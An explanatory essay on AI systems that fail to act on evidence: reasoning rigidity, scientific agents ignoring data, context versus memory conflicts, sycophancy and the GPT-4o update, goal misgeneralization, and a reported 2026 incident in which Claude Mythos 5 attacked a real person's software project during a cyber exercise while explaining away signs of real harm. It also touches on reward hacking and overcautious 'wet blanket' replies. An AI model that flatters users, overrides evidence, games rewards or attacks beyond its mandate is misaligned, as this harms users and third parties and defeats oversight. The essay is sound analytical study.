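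Agents that never mention the solution may have failed to notice that it mattered. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what they call reasoning rigidity, where a model takes in an unusual condition but then solves a more familiar problem. In one example, they changed a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits so that the rabbits were permanently infertile, which means the number of rabbits should stay the same. A model that reasoned at length concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and gave the usual answer, the Fibonacci sequence.

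The team wrote 84 modified maths problems and 80 modified puzzles. To separate misreading the new condition from overriding it, they had another language model check whether the early part of each response took that condition into account. They then calculated accuracy only for the responses that did. The table shows the puzzle results for models with and without long reasoning.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
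|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

Treating an odd condition as a typo is sometimes helpful, since people do make them. The team therefore told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as written. Three versions of this hint raised accuracy on one set of modified maths problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%, so most of the failures remained. Forcing the model to stop reasoning early raised accuracy on the same problems to 54%, but cut it from 75% to 31% on the original competition problems.

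Longer reasoning therefore made models worse at following unusual conditions, although it made gpt-oss-120b better at using injected solutions. These results are compatible. More reasoning gives an agent more chances to notice that a file in its folder matters, but it can also lead a model that has already noticed an unusual condition to explain that condition away.

This study tested only models from an earlier generation, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. But a different test on newer models also found a gap between noticing evidence and acting on it.

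### Scientific agents that notice missing data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets of gene activity in individual cells. They prepared three versions of the data for each question: one with the evidence intact, one with it removed, and one with it reversed to support a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

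Agents running three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data. When the evidence was missing, they said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence supported another option, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. They answered correctly and responded properly to both changes in only 41% of runs. Agents running GPT-5.6 models behaved similarly.

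The multiple-choice format explains some of this. An agent that has to pick something can reasonably rule out the other options or fall back on what it knows. When the evidence was missing, adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit agents earned for the original answer. The option didn't help when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported an answer.

Prior knowledge explains much of the rest. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, so the agents could still analyse the data but not recognize the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could do the analysis, but they often relied on what they already knew instead.

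A biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts well-established biology. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary. An agent that had weighed the data and rejected them should have said so, because the person relying on its answer would otherwise assume the data supported it.

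Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues found the problem in a wider range of work (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026). They ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times across eight fields, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent gathered a result but did not take it into account, and in 71% it never revised a belief. This is weaker evidence because a language model labelled the agents' written reasoning and nobody changed the results to see whether the agents would behave differently. Some of the unused results may also have required no response. Agents left evidence unused most often (82%) in tasks with a well-defined procedure, but the figure was still 60% in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses.

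### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

A model's stored knowledge, which it learned in training, can conflict with a document in its context. Suppose the document is right with probability r and the model's memory with probability m, their errors are independent, and one of them is right whenever they disagree. The probability that the document is right in a disagreement is then

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + m(1 − r)].

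This probability is above one half only when r exceeds m. If a document is 95% reliable and the model's memory is 80% reliable, the document is right in 83% of disagreements. For a famous fact that the model remembers with 99% reliability, the same document is right in only 16% of disagreements. A well-calibrated model should therefore follow the document in the first case and its memory in the second.

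*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, each preceded by a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second test, each model first gave its own answer, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed, followed by the false statement. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this test, all five models resisted the false statement more when the fact was well known, as they should under the formula.

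In the test with a single statement, four of the five models accepted the false answer almost regardless of how well known the fact was. This looks like poor judgment if the user wants the truth, but it makes sense if the model takes the statement as a premise, so the wording of the task matters. When prompted to use their own knowledge, models followed the false statement in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, compared with nearly 100% when prompted to use only the document. *Task Matters* (2025) also concludes that always following the context and always trusting memory can both do harm.

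The scientific agents face the same ambiguity. A question about which gene marks a cell type could refer to biology in general or to the supplied data. If it refers to the data, the agent shouldn't base its answer on what it remembers from other studies.

### How instruction tuning can reduce reliance on context

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good responses. This training can make the model read the user's text less carefully.

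Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked open models to find one sentence in a long, irrelevant text. Most of the models made more errors after instruction tuning. They made fewer errors when the team removed the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Llama-2-13B, for example, found 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The tuned models could still retrieve the sentence, but the markers made them less likely to. The markers also reduced the models' attention to the user's text, meaning the weight the network gives to that part of its input.

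Wang and colleagues trace this to a shortage of training examples that require the context. Suppose a user pastes in an article about France and asks for the capital. A pretrained model can answer "Paris" without the article, so training on this example does little to teach it to use what the user supplied. Whether an example teaches a model to use context therefore depends on what the model has already learned.

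The team estimated how common such examples are by measuring how much of a tuned model's attention went to the user's text as it produced each response. By their main threshold, only 10% to 23% of the examples in three popular datasets depended on the context. Attention is a rough guide to dependence, and other thresholds gave figures from 4% to 34%.

They then added a marker to the context-dependent requests during training, so that users could include it when they wanted the model to rely on their text. For Llama-2-7B trained on one of the datasets, this raised success at finding the sentence from 34% to 70%, but a rating of its general responses fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The gains were usually smaller than this, and the largest model in these training experiments had 8 billion parameters.

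The effect can develop gradually. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that reliance on context first rises and then falls during instruction tuning, while scores on standard benchmarks keep improving. A developer who watched only those scores would not notice the decline.

### Is the lower reliance sound judgment?

If the supplied context is false, relying on it less is an improvement. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. They gave each model a false sentence, such as one saying that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and had it complete a statement about the same fact. The models followed the false sentence in 65% to 87% of cases before tuning and in 22% to 37% after. The team calls the tuned models' response calibrated, because a bare assertion is poor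 evidence against a well-known fact.

The tuned models rejected the same falsehood much less often when it came in a longer passage with invented supporting details. They followed it in 88% to 99% of cases, almost as often as the original models. A well-calibrated model can reasonably give detailed passages some extra weight, since real documents with supporting detail may be more reliable on average, but it should not accept that Tokyo is the capital of Russia just because a passage mentions a government website.

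All the inserted claims were false, so the experiment can't distinguish good judgment from a general distrust of short statements. Pandere and colleagues warn that the same scepticism could make a model reject a true update, such as a one-line note that a company has moved its headquarters. Testing true and false updates of equal length would settle this. The scepticism may not extend to larger assistants. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, which used questions instead of unfinished statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted single false sentences almost every time.

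The two studies of tuning agree that it leaves the ability to read context intact. Wang and colleagues recovered much of this ability by removing the chat markers. Pandere and colleagues found that, before and after tuning, largely the same attention heads (small components that carry information between parts of the text) controlled whether a model relied on context or memory. Disabling the five heads that most promoted use of the context made the original models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often.

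### Training models to rely on context has a cost

One possible remedy is to add more context-dependent training examples. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with context base their answers more closely on the text they receive, but rely less on stored knowledge.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) measured how well models answer questions when the context is missing or wrong. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the same field as the question. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when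 the documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this context addiction.

They also proved that a longer context never increases the minimum information about the task that a model's weights must store to reach a given level of error, because the model can always ignore the extra text, as in Good's proof about free evidence. This shows that a model can store less without increasing its error when the context supplies more, but not that training will make it do so. In experiments with four artificial tasks, reliance on the context grew steadily with the number of worked examples in only two.

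The team then fine-tuned only part of each network. Updating only the attention layers, which bring in information from the context, improved results with supporting documents but made the models easier to mislead. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, made the models more accurate without documents and harder to mislead, but less accurate when the documents were right.

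## Sycophancy as dependence on the wrong input

A model that relies on its context can still be sycophantic, fitting its answer to what the user seems to want at the expense of what the evidence shows. Such an answer depends too much on the user's stated view or mood and too little on the facts, the work the user submitted, or the rest of the conversation. For example, if a user mentions chest pains early in a conversation and later cheerfully asks for a marathon training plan, a sycophantic assistant matches the cheerful tone and writes the plan without addressing the chest pains.

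A pure sycophant adjusts its answers to win the user's approval but is open-loop toward evidence, which has no effect on what it says. Its answers may vary a great deal between users, so a test that checks only whether they vary will miss the problem. In the limiting case of unconditional praise, a reviewer who calls every essay brilliant ignores nearly everything about the essay and its author except details such as the title.

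### A two-by-two test

To tell these reviewers apart, an experimenter can submit a strong essay and a weak one twice each, once with a note saying the author is proud of it and once with a note saying the author doubts it. Two submissions that differ only in the essay, or only in the note, form a counterfactual swap of a single channel. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| Reviewer | Strong, proud | Strong, doubtful | Weak, proud | Weak, doubtful | Effect of essay | Effect of author |
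|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sycophantic | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Always praising | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the essay is the average mark for the strong essay minus the average for the weak one. For the sycophantic reviewer, this is (9 + 6)/2 − (8 + 5)/2 = 1. The effect of the author is the average mark for proud authors minus the average for doubtful ones, which is (9 + 8)/2 − (6 + 5)/2 = 3. The honest reviewer responds only to the essay, the sycophant mostly to the author, and the third reviewer to neither. A single submission would show much less about these differences; for example, all three reviewers give the proud author of the strong essay an 8 or a 9.

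These two averages can still hide where the flattery occurs. A reviewer who is honest except about weak work by proud authors would give 8, 8, 8 and 4, so both effects would be 2, although all the flattery is in one cell. The experimenter should therefore also look at the four individual marks.

A sycophant might also console doubtful authors instead of agreeing with them. It could then give four 9s, like the reviewer who always praises. Adding a neutral note, in which the author expresses no opinion, would distinguish the two reviewers. If the weak essay's mark falls to 4 with the neutral note, the praise depended on the author's feelings.

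### How preference training can reward agreement

If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to score agreement highly, and a policy trained on those scores will learn to agree. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human preference judgments tend to favour responses that match the user's beliefs (cited in Li, Krishnan and Padman, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, 2026).

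A modest preference is enough to produce a large effect. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs. A standard reward model then scores agreement log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than correction. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the odds that the best policy agrees are

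0.25 × 1.5^(1/λ).

The policy agrees 27% of the time when λ is 1, 65% when it is 0.2 and 94% when it is 0.1. Weakening the penalty increases the optimization pressure, and the policy goes from usually correcting the user to almost never doing so, although the raters' preference hasn't changed. If 60% of raters had chosen the correction instead, the same pressure would have cut agreement to 0.4%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same two steps, the learning of a biased reward and its amplification by the policy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

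Users' own ratings can also carry this bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed interpersonal conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often.

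### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). Memory made the effects worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increases sycophancy broadly. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed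 too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but invented weights show how changing them could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting a user 0.5 points above agreeing, while user feedback scores agreeing 0.8 points above correcting. Correction leads by 0.24 points when the signals are weighted 80% and 20%, but agreement leads by 0.15 when they are weighted equally. If the reference model again agrees 20% of the time and λ is 0.1, this change in weights raises the policy's rate of agreement from 2% to 53%, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

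OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results from users. If users like being agreed with, an A/B test has the same bias as the thumbs-up ratings, so it isn't an independent check on them.

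The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time. There is also evidence that sycophancy often begins earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each training checkpoint. Much of it was present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning. On most benchmarks, preference training often changed it little or not at all. The paper also rated the training data using internal activity associated with sycophancy, and the four datasets rated most sycophantic for each model came from supervised fine-tuning.

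Earlier results on pretrained models conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in such models in 2023, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. All of this is compatible with OpenAI's account, because preference training amplifies whatever the reward favours. It may add little sycophancy to one model and a lot to another that learns from users' ratings. Developers who look only at the preference data may still miss most of the cause.

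### Sycophancy in personal advice

Most early tests of sycophancy gave the model a factual question and the user's wrong answer. But people who ask for personal advice seldom state a belief that anyone can look up. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of the user's self-image, in 11 models including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. For 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, they compared the models' answers with human-written ones.

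| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

GPT-4o labelled the answers, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The gap between models and people is large, but it doesn't show what the models were responding to. A model that opens every answer with sympathy, whatever the user wrote, would get a high validation score. Cheng and colleagues point out that some of that sympathy may be appropriate.

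One test of sycophancy uses 1,591 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each story, the consensus was that the writer was not in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. A model that judges the conflict consistently should clear one narrator and blame the other, but on average the tested models cleared both in 48% of pairs.

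This is better evidence, because a model can't get this result by applying unusual moral standards consistently. However, it doesn't distinguish a model that sides with whoever is speaking from one that is lenient. A model that ignored the story and cleared 69% of narrators at random would also clear both sides in 48% of pairs. It would blame both in 10% and blame the right person alone in 21%. Publishing all four combinations of verdicts would show the difference. The rewritten story may also leave out or soften details that made the narrator look guilty, so clearing both narrators may be partly a reasonable response to different evidence.

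An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also measured the opposite mistake. It used 2,000 posts whose writers were at fault, according to the top comment, and 2,000 whose writers were not. The eight models tested cleared 42% of the writers at fault on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. A model that cleared everyone would have scored 100% on this measure while never blaming an innocent writer, so both error rates are needed to tell whether a model can distinguish the two groups.

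### Repeated pushback

A user's disapproval can also change a model's answer over several turns. Li and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they sent it eight objections in random order. In some, they only asked whether the model was sure. In others, they suggested a wrong answer, claimed that most people disagreed, or insulted the model. The table shows two of the most stable models and the two least stable.

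| Model | Correct first answers | Changed at least once | Average accuracy under pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 6% | 98.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 621 | 5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning, averaged 91.3%. All of the nine reasoning models except Claude 4.5 did significantly better than GPT-4o on a measure that counts early mistakes most heavily. Claude 4.5 started with the most correct answers, so knowing more answers didn't make a model firmer. In 94 conversations, it switched between right and wrong at least three times rather than simply giving in.

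Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective objection against every model. For most models, the least effective objection was a claim to be an expert who was confident the answer was wrong. An expert's disagreement should count for more than a stranger's, so these models were not weighing objections by how informative they were. A specific alternative does give a model something to check, which may explain part of its effect.

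Li and colleagues also tried adding the model's estimated confidence to the conversation so that the model might defend the answers it was more sure of. This did not help. The confidence estimates clustered around 93.5% and had a correlation of only 0.07 with correctness, and random confidence values worked slightly better than real ones.

Every conversation in the experiment begins with a right answer, so changing it is always a mistake. The experiment therefore can't detect when a model ignores what people tell it, and a model that always did so would get a perfect score.

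### Rejecting valid corrections

Training against sycophancy can produce such a model. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this using 1,000 cases in which a model's first answer was wrong. A simulated user then offered the correct answer but said they were not sure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

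Asking a model to reason step by step had the opposite weakness. LLaMA2 accepted 75% of valid corrections this way, but the method was poor at resisting false suggestions because the model tended to find reasons for whatever the user had said. Three models trained with the paper's own method, which applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning itself, accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections and also resisted false ones well.

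Shortcut learning would predict this over-correction. If the user's suggestion is wrong in every training example, rejecting it always works, so training gives the model no incentive to check it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training pairs of this kind, each containing a question and the same question with a user who prefers an incorrect answer. The model learns to respond to both as it would to the plain question, which directly trains it to be open-loop toward the suggestion. The evaluation measures how often the model picks the suggested answer and how accurate it is without a suggestion. Neither measurement shows whether the model would still accept a correct suggestion after getting a question wrong. Including correct suggestions in the training pairs, with the right answer as the target, would remove the shortcut.

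The effect of over-correction on accuracy depends on how often the model is initially right. Suppose users object to every answer, offering the right one when the model is wrong and a wrong one when it is right. A stubborn model accepts 30% of valid corrections and 5% of false ones, while an open-minded model accepts 75% and 20%. If both start with 80 right answers out of 100, the stubborn model ends with 82 and the open-minded one with 79. If both start with 50, the stubborn model ends with about 63 and the open-minded one with about 78. A developer who tests only on easy questions will therefore prefer the stubborn model, even though it does worse on hard questions, where users have more errors to correct.

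Some evaluations separate cases where pushback moves a model to a right answer from cases where it moves the model to a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a benchmark of three leading models that calls the first progressive sycophancy and the second regressive sycophancy. The term "progressive sycophancy" is odd, because the change may be ordinary learning from a correction. The important measure is the gap between the rates at which a model accepts valid and false corrections. A model that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 75% of false ones is mostly giving in, whereas one that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 10% of false ones is checking them.

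### What developers have reported in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the first half of 2026, reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Training that partly replaces one bias with another would be expected to produce this pattern, although the increase was small.

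The headline results from autumn 2026 focus on other risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra does not mention sycophancy, even though the company promised after the GPT-4o withdrawal to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. The omission is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the tests, because a summary can leave out unremarkable results. In the model's full system card, OpenAI reports progress on the opposite error, finding Astra less likely than its predecessors to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Even-handedness is related to sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would adapt to each user's politics, but the rating reveals little about how the model reviews an essay or handles a correction.

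Results can also depend on how people access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied Cheng and colleagues' tests to the same models through their chat interfaces and through the API, which software developers use. Most benchmarks use the API, so their figures may not match what ordinary users see.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

Not all dependence on the user's view is a fault, because users are often right. The formula for a document that contradicts a model's memory also applies to a user who disagrees with the model. If the model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and the user 60%, the user is right in 14% of their disagreements, so the model should keep its answer but become slightly less confident. If the user is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the user is right in 68% of the disagreements, and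 the model should change its answer.

The objection has less force when the model can examine the evidence itself. An author's pride in an essay may correlate with its quality, but it adds little information for a reviewer who has read the essay. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the user's view and the truth, conditional on the rest of the evidence. This is close to zero for a sum that the model can check, so any effect of the user's opinion on the answer is an error. But the user may be the only source on what happened at their workplace yesterday. A fair test should therefore use tasks that the model can check completely, or estimate how far the user's opinion would move a well-informed judge and penalize only the excess.

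Testers can also vary how much the user is likely to know. A model that treats opinions as evidence should change its answer more for a user who has measured something than for one who has guessed, and hardly at all for one who just likes a particular answer. A sycophantic model might change its answer equally for all three.

Another option is to keep the opinion but attribute it to someone else. "My colleague thinks the answer is A" is about as informative as "I think the answer is A" if the two people are equally reliable, but only the second lets the model please the user by agreeing. The difference between the model's responses to the two versions is a fairly direct measure of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting users' requests in the third person as a remedy, with mixed results, and the same rewriting could serve as this test.

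Finally, a tester can separate what users believe from what they hope. A patient may believe that a lump is malignant while hoping that it is not. If the patient's belief is evidence at all, it should slightly raise a model's estimate that the lump is malignant, whereas a model that tells users what they hope to hear will become more reassuring.

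## Whether ignoring evidence is an alignment failure

An assistant that tells patients what they hope to hear and a robot that lifts an empty gripper both fail to act on evidence, but they may fail for different reasons. A system is aligned if it acts as its designers intend. Most researchers call a system incompetent if it falls short because it lacks a skill, and "misaligned" only if it uses its skills towards something its designers did not want.

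The argument that ignoring evidence can be misalignment runs as follows:

1. The designers want the system's action to depend on some fact.
2. The system receives evidence of that fact and could use it.
3. Training rewarded behaviour that does not depend on the fact.
4. Therefore, when the fact changes, the system acts competently against the designers' wishes.

The first three premises make it likely that the system will do the wrong thing when the fact changes, but they don't imply that it will do so competently. The conclusion therefore needs a fourth premise, that the system's other skills keep working in the new situation and bring about some outcome. A robot that lifts an empty gripper, for example, moves its arm smoothly but achieves nothing.

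### Testing the premises

The designers' wishes are easiest to establish when they concern something specific, such as stopping at red lights. Sometimes, though, the designers haven't decided what they want. If nobody chose whether a scientific agent should answer from the supplied data or from general biology, an answer based on general biology doesn't go against anyone's wishes.

"Could use it" can mean that a network of the same design could have learned to use the evidence or, more strongly, that the trained policy already has the ability and shows it when prompted differently. Agents that left a solution file unopened, but ran it when told to, could use the evidence in the stronger sense. A network that recognizes cows only by the grass around them may meet only the weaker standard, which makes it look more incompetent than misaligned.

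The claim that training "rewarded" the behaviour is often too strong. In many cases the score was the same whether the policy used the evidence or ignored it, as when going on red isn't penalised. Unlike the other premises, this one explains where the behaviour came from and why more training of the same kind won't remove it. But the behaviour would go against the designers' wishes just as much if a random fault in the weights had produced it.

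### An agent that runs past the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a list of moves. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

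Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Koch and colleagues say that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. By this standard, the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level.

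We could also say that the agent had no response to the coin. This is compatible with saying that its goal was to reach the end of the level, because the first description concerns a single input channel and the second concerns what the agent's responses to everything else achieve. The competing description is that the agent keeps moving right and dodges whatever is in the way. Moving the coin can't distinguish this from a goal of reaching the end, but an experimenter could do so with levels in which the route to the end doubles back to the left.

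| Agent | Coin halfway along the level | Coin at the end, route doubles back |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | Takes the coin | Follows the route |
| Seeks the end of the level | Runs past | Follows the route |
| Moves right and dodges | Runs past | Gets stuck |

The experimenter would have to check that the agent can handle such routes, since it might get stuck only because they are unfamiliar. An agent that runs past the coin might still lean slightly towards it. To test whether the agent is strictly open-loop with respect to the coin, the experimenter could pause the game, move only the coin, and see whether the agent's response changes.

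A second experiment gives better evidence of a goal. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in randomly generated mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching the corner of a new maze takes navigation, so a simple tendency to move in one direction explains the agent's behavior less well here than in the first experiment.

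In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, then faced twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This agent responded to both keys and chests, so a system can pursue the wrong goal even when it attends to the relevant objects.

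CoinRun meets most of the premises. The designers attached the reward to the coin, the coin was visible, and reaching the end earned the same reward in training. But the premise that the agent "could use it" is clearly true only in the weak sense. Koch and colleagues trained other agents with the coin in a random place in 2% to 11% of cases, and these agents missed the coin less often as the percentage rose. A network of this design can therefore learn to follow the coin, but nothing shows that the original agent already knew how.

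### A model that attacked a real person

The ability was present in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated computer network. The model also had internet access, and it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

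The attack was the worst of several. AISI's August account counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of the exercise with several models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

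During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting simulated "personas". If it had good reason to think so, the attack was an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the target was a real, unrelated person on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the attack.

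The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section of instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Over this range, evidence that the target was real changed Mythos 5's answers (closed-loop) but not whether it attacked (open-loop). The model could interpret the evidence, so the case meets the strong reading of "could use it". The designers also clearly did not want the attacks, because nobody testing a model wants it to attack strangers.

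Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked whether the target was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

The replays were simulations, so a model that doubted the clarifications was in a sense right. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings on Mythos 5. They also note that limits on a task usually come from the user or developer rather than a summary, which may be why the added section didn't stop every attack.

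The premise about training has the least support. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of separate but similar incidents, including one with Mythos 5. Anthropic found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single cause.

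### Ignored evidence or indifference?

When Mythos 5 attacked, it might have reasoned without the evidence, explained it away, or accepted that the target was real and continued anyway. All three produce the same attack rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone which happened.

Inattention accounts for part of the behaviour. In the replays, only 11% to 57% of runs with attacks, depending on the model, contained any written reasoning about harm to real people.

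There is also good evidence that Mythos 5 explained away signs that its target was real. When asked whether the target was real, it often gave arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target's project was bait, although many human programmers use such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the attack must be part of it. The researchers catalogued 15 such arguments, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas some ordinary mistakes would probably have favoured the conclusion that it was real.

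Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Less capable Anthropic models produced fewer invalid arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain it. As the task went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to describe the target as simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

Biased beliefs are probably not the whole explanation, because an agent that cared about the harm should have stopped while it was still unsure. Suppose an attack gains G if the target is simulated and does harm H if the target is real, and let p be the probability that the target is real. Attacking is worthwhile only if

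p < G/(G + H).

If the harm is 100 times the gain, the agent should hold back unless it is about 99% sure that the target is simulated, so being 90% sure would not justify acting.

Anthropic's investigation separates these two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness, and finds signs of both. In its incident, Mythos 5 several times responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way, which suggests indifference. But it stopped when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence, so it wasn't completely indifferent.

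Another model in that investigation, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack significantly reduced the attack rate. The designers mainly want an attack to depend on permission, since security testers legitimately attack real systems whose owners have agreed. A useful follow-up would therefore vary the two facts independently, making it certain whether the target is real or simulated and whether the attack is allowed or forbidden. If only permission affected the attack rate, the model would be obeying rules without giving weight to harm.

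### A visible score and a hidden one

Outside researchers can't retrain Mythos 5 under different rewards, but they can do this with small models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (June 2026) converted simple grid games into text. In some of the games, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the designers actually want. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward alone.

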